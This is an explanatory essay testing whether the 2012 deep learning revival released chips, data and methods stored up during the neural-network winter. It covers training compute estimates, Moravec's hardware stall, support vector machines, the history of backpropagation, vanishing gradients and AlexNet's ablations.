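# The deep learning revival of 2012 as a release of chips, data and ideas stored up during the AI winter

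## What does it mean to say that deep learning released stored-up inputs?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, and most AI systems now in use depend on it. Neural networks date back to the 1950s, attracted renewed interest in the 1980s and fell out of favour from the mid-1990s. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet. Within a few years, neural networks had displaced rival methods across most of AI.

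*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) poses the obvious question: why did it take fifty years? One popular answer is accumulation. Fast chips, large collections of labelled data, workable methods and a few people who understood them had built up separately, with little visible effect, until somebody put them together. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the work on the ImageNet dataset, has told the story this way. In an interview that Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes, Li said of 2012 that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time": neural networks, big data and GPU computing. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip for drawing video games that does many simple calculations at once.)

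The story is attractive, but it is vague enough to fit almost any sudden success. Testing it requires a version that the historical record could contradict, and a few concepts are needed to state that version.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The most popular function, according to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training changes only the weights, and a large network may have hundreds of millions of them.

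To train the network, a program feeds it a few examples, compares its outputs with the correct answers, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this many thousands of times with fresh examples. The hard part is calculating how much a weight deep inside the network contributed to the error. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule of calculus, working from the output back to the input.

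A network with one unit per layer shows how backpropagation works. If the input is 1, the first weight 2 and the second weight 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the error, defined as half the squared difference, is 0.5. The error rises at a rate of 6 − 5 = 1 as the output rises. The second weight multiplies a signal of 2, so its own rate is 2 × 1 = 2. Carrying the 1 back through the second weight multiplies it by 3, and multiplying that by the input of 1 gives the first weight a rate of 3. Moving each weight by a hundredth of its rate in the opposite direction changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98, which lowers the output to about 5.87 and the error to about 0.38. The same method works for millions of weights, and one backward pass gives all the rates.

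A greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 numbers, and connecting each of them to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 1.6 billion weights. A convolutional network needs far fewer because it slides a small filter, such as one with 25 weights, across the whole picture. It can reuse the filter because a pattern that detects an edge in one corner will detect an edge anywhere. Pooling layers then keep only the strongest response in each small patch, so small shifts in position matter less. Higher layers combine edges into motifs, motifs into parts, and parts into objects.

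### Training compute, and why a GPU suits it

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. They count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. A larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the growth in training compute, estimates the compute used to train AlexNet in two ways. The first multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes through them and 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. OpenAI doubles the result because each step is two operations, then triples it to include the backward computation as well as the forward one, which gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The second method uses training time. Two GPUs, each with a top speed of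 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, ran for about five and a half days. OpenAI assumes that they achieved a third of that speed, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Both estimates are roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which a machine running at a full petaflop per second would complete in about eight minutes.

Nearly all of these operations are part of matrix multiplications. A layer's weights form a grid W, with one row per unit, and a batch of examples forms a grid X, with one column per example. The layer's weighted sums are the product WX. A layer of 1,000 units given a batch of 100 examples has 100,000 sums to compute, and none depends on any other, so they can all be computed at the same time.

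The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is poor at multiplying large matrices. It works through instructions largely in sequence, and according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), data must reach it from memory along a single channel, which large matrix products soon overload. Game graphics also consist of matrix calculations, and drawing them means working on different patches of the screen at once, so GPU designers put many small processors on one chip. Each of AlexNet's GPUs had 512 processors.

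*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) puts the speed-up at a factor of 50 or more in some cases, while LeCun and colleagues put it at 10 or 20 for the speech-recognition networks of 2009. If chips double in power every two years, even a tenfold gain equals nearly seven years of chip progress, and a fiftyfold gain about eleven.

### Which winter?

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall. Accounts usually list two, one in the mid-1970s and one from about 1987 to the early 1990s, but the dates vary. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) dates the first from the late 1960s into the 1980s and ends the second in the mid-1990s.

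In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s. He says the real slump began when the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) collapsed. *Between the Booms*, his later column in the same magazine, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its low around 1999.

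Neural networks had their winter later than the rest of AI. They came back into fashion in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, and Haigh recalls that computer scientists found them new and exciting in the mid-1990s, during the general AI slump. LeCun and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned them by the late 1990s. A former sceptic from computer vision, introducing the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, remembers an inside joke from the period that putting "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

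The idea of stored-up inputs is meant to explain this neural-network winter, from about 1995 to 2012. It fits the 1970s badly because few people understood how to train a multilayer network before the mid-1980s, and surplus chips would have been of little use without that knowledge.

### A toy model

An input is anything that progress in AI draws on, such as computing power, data, methods, trained people or money. Hooker calls the central idea the "Anna Karenina principle", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. It holds that an undertaking needs several things at once, and that lacking any one of them is enough to make it fail. Hooker gives the early example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he lacked precise enough parts. Others had to rediscover its main concepts a century later. Applied to AI, the principle implies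 that while one input is missing or neglected, the others can grow for years almost unnoticed, and that output jumps once the missing one becomes available.

In the simplest arithmetic version, output equals the scarcest input:

output = min(chips, data, methods in use)

In a simplified model, computing power, data and the methods in use all start at 1 in year 0. Computing power doubles every two years, so after seven doublings it reaches 128 in year 14. Data grows at least as fast. The methods in use stay at 1 because most researchers have abandoned the ones that could exploit more computing power. In year 14, the whole field adopts those methods all at once.

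| Year | Chips | Methods in use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 14, before adoption | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| 14, after adoption | 128 | no longer a limit | 128 |
| 16 | 256 | no longer a limit | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | no longer a limit | 1,024 |

Output jumps 128-fold, to exactly the level it would have reached if nobody had neglected the methods. The size of the jump depends on the next scarcest input. If data had grown only 16-fold, output would have risen only 16-fold, leaving an eightfold surplus of chips idle.

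Overnight adoption is an extreme case. If adoption took four years, output would climb from 1 in year 14 to 512 in year 18. It would double nine times in 48 months, or about once every five months, while chips kept doubling every 24 months.

The model is crude. Real inputs can partly substitute for one another, and 128 times the computing power does not make a system 128 times as good. The flat stretch before year 14 is also too flat. In an addendum to its analysis, OpenAI found that the compute behind well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and that AI winters made little difference. The older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, but that is enough to show the trend over half a century. Researchers were evidently using faster computers all along, so the ordinary improvement of chips cannot be all that had accumulated by 2012. The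 extra power of GPUs and the option of running many of them together are better candidates.

### Overhang, stock and flow

The gap between the chips column and the output column is an overhang. Writers on AI first used the word more narrowly. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a "computing overhang" as the large amount of cheap computing power that might exist by the time somebody works out the software for human-level intelligence, so that huge numbers of copies could run at once. *Hardware overhang* (2018), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, uses the term in the same sense. The group's later piece, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, applies the idea to catch-up growth after a ban on AI progress, and suggests that such growth is uncommon.

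For 2012, it works best to define an overhang broadly, as a gap between what existing inputs would allow and what people are doing with them, which can close quickly once someone tries. Whether there was an overhang then depends on which inputs already existed. Hooker holds that the methods were ready decades early and that suitable hardware was missing. If so, there was little overhang for most of the neural-network winter, because the chips of the day would not have allowed much more than researchers were getting, and the hardware they needed came late. In the toy model, the chips are in place and the methods are neglected. Both cases end in a jump, but only in the toy model could people have had it years sooner by changing their minds.

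The difference between a stock and a flow affects what happens after the release. A stock is a built-up amount that people can draw down only once, while a flow renews itself every year. In the toy model, the 128-fold gain is a stock, and the doubling of chips every two years is a flow. Photographs already on the web are a stock of data, and the pictures that people upload each month are a flow. A published method does not wear out, but adopting it gives a field a gain only once. A field's share of the world's chips can likewise rise a hundredfold, from a thousandth to a tenth, but after that at most a tenfold gain is left.

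Confusing catch-up with the flow of new chips leads to bad forecasts. An observer who saw only the four years of catch-up, from year 14 to year 18, and extended the trend for another four would forecast a further 512-fold rise, while the flow of new chips would deliver only a fourfold rise.

### What the record should show

If stored-up inputs explain 2012, four things ought to be true.

1. The inputs existed before anyone combined them. Backpropagation was in wide circulation from 1986. Nvidia, the GPU maker, announced CUDA, which opened its chips to programs other than graphics, in 2006, and Li's team released ImageNet in 2009. By those dates the full set was available for only about three years before AlexNet, which leaves room for an overhang, though a much shorter one than the length of the winter suggests.

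2. They grew for reasons that had nothing to do with neural networks. Otherwise the winter would have starved them too. AI Impacts makes the general point that an input will keep improving through a pause if the paused technology is a small part of its market, as record-breaking cars are for jet engines. The former sceptic in Communications of the ACM credits video games for the GPUs, and people's wish to share their photographs on sites such as Flickr for the data. If it turned out that neural-network researchers had themselves driven the development of GPUs, that would count against the explanation.

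3. The first users gained abruptly. A team that combined the inputs should have pulled well clear of rivals who had the same images to train on, and could buy the same chips, but kept to older methods. A run of modest improvements starting years earlier would look more like ordinary progress.

4. Growth slowed once the stock ran out, falling back to the pace of the slowest-growing input. This is the hardest of the four to check, because success attracts money, and money buys more chips, data and people. If growth stayed fast long after 2012, the store may have been deeper than it looked, or a new flow may have taken its place. Telling those apart requires separate figures for how much of the growth came from better chips and how much from buying more of them.

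## What had stalled before 2012, and what had not?

In 2000, the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" or "variational methods" were more likely to be. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, reports this but gives no figure for the correlation. The conference itself had grown out of small meetings held in the 1980s to discuss one particular neural network, according to Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*. The correlation does not prove prejudice, since weaker papers may simply have used the older term, but either way it would have discouraged students from choosing neural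 networks as a thesis topic.

Neural networks' reputation remained poor. Yann LeCun, in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, recalls a "black period" in which people mocked them. Understanding AI's writer, then a graduate student at Princeton, left a lecture in autumn 2008 with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

Neural networks still performed well while research on them slowed. Simard and colleagues set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, with an error of 0.4%, against 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison, or about 40 mistakes against 60 on 10,000 test images. In the same year, an ensemble of neural networks won a NIPS contest in picking out useful variables, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. Banks also kept using networks to detect credit card fraud. Simard and colleagues blamed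 the slowdown in research on a belief that training a network took "arcane black magic". They also noted that their hardware was about thirty times faster than eight years earlier, which let them make hundreds of passes through the data. That speedup amounts to a doubling every 19 or 20 months, in the middle of the neural-network winter.

### The appeal of support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In the simplest case, each example is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1, and training means choosing weights w and an offset b so as to

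minimise ½‖w‖², subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

The gap has width 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a wider gap. Finding the widest gap is a convex problem, which means that the quantity to be minimised is shaped like a bowl, and going downhill from any permitted starting point leads to the same bottom. A neural network's error has many valleys, so two training runs that start from different random weights can end in different ones.

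Straight boundaries are not enough for most problems, so SVMs add features. Suppose one class sits at −2 and 2 on a line and the other at 0. No single cut separates them. Adding each point's square as a feature gives the first class the value 4 and the second 0, so a cut at 2 works. The "kernel trick" gives the same result with enormous numbers of extra features, because the calculation needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of examples, not the features themselves. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. Ten thousand examples make about 50 million pairs, and a million make about 500 billion.

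In the 1990s few people had a million labelled examples, so this mattered little. In a tutorial on SVMs, Colin Campbell of Bristol University stressed that they have few settings to adjust and that users don't have to find the architecture by experiment. SVMs also came with a theory of why they should do well on new data. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that SVMs and several other methods often beat deep networks on small datasets and lose to them on large ones. A researcher who compared methods on the datasets of 1998 therefore had good reason to choose the SVM, though the results gave little indication of what would happen with a hundred times more data.

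In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton (2012) criticized SVMs for learning only one layer of weights, on top of fixed features. They cannot learn to combine edges into motifs and motifs into parts.

### A bet at Bell Labs

SVMs came out of one of the main centres of neural-network research. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates the invention of SVMs with the kernel trick to 1991, when she was working in Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs, and LeCun were also in the group. Hinton's lecture describes two bets that Jackel and Vapnik made in 1995.

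Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical explanation of why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, with a side condition that Vapnik would win anyway if he were the one to find it. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost: the theory did not arrive, and people kept using the networks. Their shared mistake, in Hinton's view, was to think that the future of networks turned on theory, when the obstacle was practical. Computers had been thousands of times too slow, and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. (Hinton added that researchers had also started their networks with badly chosen weights.)

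Hinton had good reason to favour this account when he spoke in the year of AlexNet, but the arithmetic is plausible. Doubling every two years from 1995 to 2012 multiplies computing power by about 360, and the further factor of 10 to 50 from GPUs brings the total to between 3,600 and 18,000. If Hinton's "thousands" is right, general neglect cannot have delayed the breakthrough by anything close to the full seventeen years. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports a talk in which Vapnik acknowledged deep learning's practical success but still saw it as something of a brute-force approach.

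### Moravec's big freeze

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI as a whole had "marked time" for thirty years because its programs ran on computers that got no faster. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and estimated that a robot with 1 MIPS can follow a white line on a mottled floor.

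From the 1950s to the mid-1980s, the computers AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS or less, while their price fell. The pioneers of the 1950s had the largest computers of their day, such as the IBM 704, which delivered a good fraction of 1 MIPS. In the 1960s their funders paid for medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars and had about the same power. Military support for research fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s AI laboratories made do with PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a Vax, which provided 1 MIPS for $100,000. By the middle of the decade individual researchers had their own Sun-3 workstations, which provided about 1 MIPS for about $10,000.

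Over those three decades general computing power grew about 100,000-fold. AI researchers used the gain to get cheaper computers and more of them, so the power available to any single program hardly changed. By 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and there was no point in buying anything cheaper. From then on the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. The main exception was chess, where computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Moravec estimated that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess with the power of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer.

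The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He first asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, the field should have dismissed most of its researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best one, Moravec needed figures for the best machines, and some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, a kind of parallel supercomputer, before 1990.

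Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that some of its leaders had taught their students not to want one. He estimated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have multiplied each remaining site's computing power by 100, worth about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each remaining site would still have had ten times as much computing power. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few people suddenly received vast computing power, and that discovery depends partly on luck, which requires many people trying. Hanson ended by saying that Moravec needed a formula relating discoveries to both researchers and machines. He argued that without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions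 of people on the day hardware became cheap enough.

Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked the fields that suited his argument. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, which faster chips do not supply. Moravec answered that they had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought, but agreed that terabytes of accumulated knowledge would also be necessary. Hanson had the stronger argument, since even vision turned out to need a very large stock of labelled pictures as well as fast chips.

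### How training compute could grow during a freeze

OpenAI's finding of a two-year doubling from 1959 to 2012 seems to contradict Moravec outright. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a study by researchers linked to the forecasting group Epoch AI, reached a similar result with more data. Across 19 notable systems from 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% range of 17 to 29 months. Moravec's own figure for computing in general, a 100,000-fold rise in thirty years, works out at a doubling every 21.7 months. Learning systems apparently kept pace with the computer industry through the whole period in which AI's computers were supposed to have stood still. (After about 2010 the doubling time fell to around six months.)

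Both accounts can be right, because one describes the typical machine and the other the best, a distinction Hanson made. Moravec described the computer on an ordinary AI researcher's desk. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems for their citations, historical importance or record results, and OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of computing for their time.

MIPS also differs from training compute because it measures speed, while training compute is a total that even a slow machine can raise by running for longer. The trend line of Sevilla and colleagues passes through roughly 7 × 10^5 operations in 1960 and 8 × 10^10 in 1990. Counting one instruction per operation, a 1-MIPS computer would finish the first job in under a second and the second in about a day. In practice an operation often took several instructions, so the second job might have needed a week. Training compute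 could therefore have followed this trend for thirty years without computers getting any faster.

Neither series is good enough to rule out a shorter stall. One has nineteen systems over 58 years, or about one every three years, and OpenAI's has only ten papers from before 2012. The tenfold uncertainty in OpenAI's older estimates equals six or seven years of growth at the usual pace. That is enough to hide a five-year stall, but not a thirty-year stall at the top of the field, which would have left the best systems tens of thousands of times below the trend.

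For 2012, the dates matter more than the dispute. Moravec's freeze ended in 1990, about five years before the neural-network winter began. Neural networks fell out of favor while the computers available to AI researchers were improving fastest.

### Lisp machines, a stock that nobody used

The specialised computers of the 1980s AI boom became obsolete rather than adding to a store of hardware for later use. Lisp was the main programming language of AI, and a Lisp machine was a workstation with circuits designed to run it efficiently. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that grew out of work at MIT, sold them, as did Texas Instruments and Xerox. Perhaps 7,000 existed by 1988, but the market was already collapsing because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp at a lower price. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics lasted as a public company until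 1996.

Lisp machines played no part in the revival. Their circuits helped with the bookkeeping of symbolic programs, such as reclaiming unused memory, whereas neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications. The machines would also have been too slow to be useful by 2012. Even at a generous 5 MIPS each, all 7,000 together would have provided 35,000 MIPS, which seventy 500-MIPS computers could match in 1998. Because computers lose their value too quickly to be worth storing, a hardware overhang has to consist of chips that factories are currently making for other customers.

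Machines built for parallel computing fared little better in AI. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. In half a dozen attempts, Moravec never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors spent so long passing data to one another. Moravec's own workstation already ran at 20 MIPS. Special hardware for robot vision, Moravec wrote, usually took about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less. When another commentator defended specialised chips, Moravec agreed that the graphics hardware then appearing in computers was a good example, but thought that "even there the advantage may be fleeting".

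### What people would not pay for

Neither chips nor machine learning stalled during the neural-network winter. Hearst reported in *Support vector machines* that SVMs were producing impressive results in sorting text by 1998, and speech recognisers learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. The prestige of neural networks did stall, as did the willingness to spend heavily on training a large one. Moravec's history of tight budgets shows the same reluctance across AI in earlier decades, though it is not direct evidence about funding for neural networks after 1995.

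One experiment suggests how much room for larger training runs this reluctance left. Around 2000, Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards at the Australian National University linked 196 Pentium III processors, ordinary personal-computer chips, and trained a network with 1.73 million weights to read printed Japanese characters from 9 million examples. The work, described in *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (posted online in 2019), won a prize for price and performance, at 92 cents for each million operations per second. If every weight took part once per example, a single pass through the data needed about 9 × 10^13 operations, more than twenty times what the trend of Sevilla and colleagues implies for a notable system in 2000. That trend did not reach the same level until about 2008.

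## Which methods already existed, and which still had to be invented?

Yuille and Liu (2018) write in *Deep Nets* that almost all the basic ideas behind many successful neural networks date from the wave of interest in the 1980s and 1990s. But researchers introduced several new techniques between 2006 and 2012. If the revival depended on those techniques, it needed methods that came as late as the chips, and less had been stored up during the AI winter.

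### Backpropagation, invented several times

The simplest way to train a network is trial and error: change one weight slightly, see whether the error falls, and keep the change if it does. Hinton (2006) dismisses this as hopelessly inefficient for large networks. Testing each of AlexNet's 60 million weights once would mean running the network 60 million times. Backpropagation finds which way to change every weight with about three times the computation needed to run the network once.

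Control engineers already worked backwards from errors in the 1950s, for example to calculate how pressing a car's pedal at each moment affects where the car ends up. Liu argues in *backstory of backpropagation* that a slight generalisation of their method would have produced backpropagation. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, worked out the general method in a master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Paul Werbos developed it for neural networks in the 1970s but struggled to publish until the early 1980s. *Who invented backpropagation?* also lists related 1985 work by Parker and by LeCun. Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1982, and his 1986 paper with Hinton and Williams made it widely known.

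Researchers still argue over who deserves credit for backpropagation. The most persistent critic of the usual story is Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) dates the method to 1970 and its use in neural networks to 1982. Hinton largely agrees on this point, telling Martin Ford in an interview that many people had invented versions of it before Rumelhart and that press reports naming Hinton as the inventor were "completely wrong". *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (Cai and Yuan, 2020) covers a later round of the dispute and credits the 1986 paper with proposing the method's general use in neural networks. Liu's verdict seems fair: Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity", Werbos has both, and Rumelhart has paternity without priority. By any of these accounts, backpropagation was in circulation about ten years before the neural-network winter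 began.

Neural-network researchers of the 1960s missed backpropagation, which puzzles Liu. One of Liu's guesses is that they thought of neurons as switches that output either 0 or 1. A small change in a weight usually leaves a switch's output unchanged, so calculus can't show which way to move the weight. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known networks of the period, usually wired the first layer at random, froze it and trained only the second. Backpropagation needs units with a smooth response, and the choice of response later turned out to matter a great deal.

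### Networks for images and for sequences

Convolutional networks go back to the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima developed in Japan around 1979. It alternated layers that detect a pattern with layers that tolerate small shifts in the pattern's position, but Fukushima did not train it with backpropagation. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs combined this kind of network with backpropagation. Their network learned to read handwritten postcode digits from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. It had 9,760 weights, took three days to train on a Sun workstation and misread 5% of the test digits. According to Communications of the ACM, small filters reduced the computation enough for the weak computers of the time. By 1998 LeCun's group had built a larger version and published the MNIST digits.

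AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many weights as the 1989 network. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) nevertheless describes it as basically the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for years, with a few novelties.

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design for sequences such as speech or text. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own output back in at the next step. To learn that a word depends on another word 100 steps earlier, it has to carry the error signal back through all 100 steps. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, less than one part in 37,000 survives. An LSTM network has memory cells that add new information to what they already hold, so the signal can be multiplied by about 1 at each step back through a cell. Gates, which are units with outputs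 between 0 and 1, control what enters the cell and what the rest of the network can read from it. AlexNet didn't need LSTM because it classified single pictures, but the method was available when researchers turned to speech and translation.

### Why signals vanished

Networks with many ordinary layers suffer from the same problem as recurrent ones. Hochreiter analysed it in 1991, and it has become known as the vanishing-gradient problem. For decades a popular choice of unit was the sigmoid, which squeezes any sum x into the range from 0 to 1:

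s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), with slope s(x) × (1 − s(x)).

The sigmoid's slope is greatest at x = 0, where it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope and by the weight at each layer. In a chain of ten sigmoid units with weights of 1, the signal that reaches the bottom is at most 0.25^10, or about a millionth, of the original. The lowest layer therefore learns about a million times more slowly than the top one. The signal shrinks even faster away from zero, since the slope at x = 5 is below 0.007. A related function, tanh, has a maximum slope of 1, but it also flattens out, and its slope is about 0.01 by x = 3.

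A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and has a slope of 1 for every positive sum, so ten active units in a row don't weaken the training signal passing back through them. An inactive unit passes nothing back, but different pictures activate different units, so most weights are eventually updated.

Rectified units solve only part of the problem, because the weights multiply the signal too. Ten successive weights of 0.5 shrink it about a thousandfold, and ten of 2 enlarge it by as much. Training a deep network therefore also requires starting weights of the right size.

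### What researchers added between 2006 and 2012

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round the problem by training a network one layer at a time, a technique called pretraining. In one common version, the bottom layer first learns features from which it can reconstruct the input picture. The next layer learns to reconstruct those features, and so on upwards. None of this requires labels. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network on a smaller set of labelled examples, starting from weights that are already useful. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton presented this as a solution to the two problems that had put deep networks out of favour, the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights.

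In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed choosing random starting weights with a variance of 2 / (n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the layers below and above the connections. For two layers of 100 units, that gives a standard deviation of 0.1. Each unit then adds up 100 random contributions, which multiplies the typical size of a signal by 0.1 × √100 = 1, leaving it unchanged. A standard deviation of 0.01 would instead shrink the signal tenfold at every layer. Weights that are too large push tanh units onto the flat part of their curve, where learning stops, as a lecture by Krishna (2025) shows.

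Rectified units came into use in deep learning at about the same time. They made pretraining unnecessary, which Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall as "an unexpected and pleasant surprise".

Dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012, reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. At every training step, the program switches off each unit in a layer independently with a probability of one half. Because any of the other units may be off, each has to learn something that is useful in many combinations. During testing, the program keeps all the units on and halves their outputs to compensate.

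Some of these additions were older than they looked. Schmidhuber's history dates rectified units to 1969, and *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) traces them to experiments on nerve fibres in the 1950s and to neuroscientists' models. In LeCun's 1989 network, the range of each unit's starting weights already depended on how many inputs the unit had. Pretraining was new, but other methods soon replaced it as a way of making deep networks trainable. A University of Maryland lecture lists this "bag of tricks": sensible starting weights, rectified units, limits on the size of weights, dropout and convolution. Pretraining helped the revival mainly by persuading people that deep networks could be trained at all, though it later became important again for learning from unlabelled text.

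### A big network and an old algorithm

By 2010, many researchers believed that deep networks needed either convolution or pretraining. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain networks had really failed or whether nobody had trained a big one for long enough.

They built five networks with between two and nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output), using tanh units and no convolution, pretraining, rectified units or dropout. They trained the networks with plain backpropagation on a single GPU. Before each pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images, a program rotated, stretched and warped the digits in new ways, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

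The best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, and it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record of 0.39% belonged to a convolutional network with pretraining, and Simard and colleagues had reached 0.40% in 2003. The plain network had at least caught up with far more elaborate ones, but a gap of four or five digits in 10,000 could easily be luck, so the result doesn't show that it was better. Size helped, since the smallest of the five networks, with 1.3 million weights, made 49 mistakes. The nine-layer network made 44, so extra depth alone didn't guarantee improvement.

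The starting weights help explain why the signals did not vanish. Cireşan and colleagues drew them uniformly at random from between −0.05 and 0.05, a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.029. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, these weights multiply a signal by about 0.9, and the team's version of tanh had a slope of 1.14 near zero. Together they multiply the signal by about 1.04 per layer, close to the factor of 1 that Glorot and Bengio aimed for with their rule.

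The best network took 114.5 hours to train. The GPU ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the computer's ordinary processor, which would have needed around six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors had been at least 20 times slower when LeCun's group tested similar but smaller networks in the 1990s. At that speed, the same training run would have taken over ten years, so researchers in 1998 could have described the method but could not have shown on a single machine that it worked.

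Small black-and-white digits are an easy case, partly because a program can produce endless realistic variations of them. But a year later, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Ciresan, Meier and others in the same group, reported the best published results on two sets of object pictures, with errors of 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10. The group used convolutional networks on GPUs, again with simple backpropagation, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones.

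### Taking AlexNet apart

Researchers often test whether part of a system matters by removing it and measuring how much worse the system performs, which is called ablation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did this for several parts of AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They mostly report the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. The full network's top-5 error on the 2010 contest images was 17.0%.

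Damping a unit's response when neighbouring filters also gave strong responses lowered AlexNet's error by 1.2 percentage points. Letting the patches in the pooling layers overlap lowered it by 0.3. Spreading the network over two GPUs, which allowed twice as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, lowered it by 1.2 points compared with a smaller version on one GPU. These gains add up to roughly 2.7 points, though they may overlap, while AlexNet won the 2012 contest by nearly 11 points.

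The paper gives no such figures for rectified units or dropout, the two additions most likely to have been decisive, but it does report how much rectified units sped up training. On the small CIFAR-10 images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh units. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, its training run of five to six days would have taken about a month with tanh. A sixfold gain equals roughly five years of chip progress at a doubling every two years, and it came from one line of code. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise, though a month-long training run would have been possible, if tedious.

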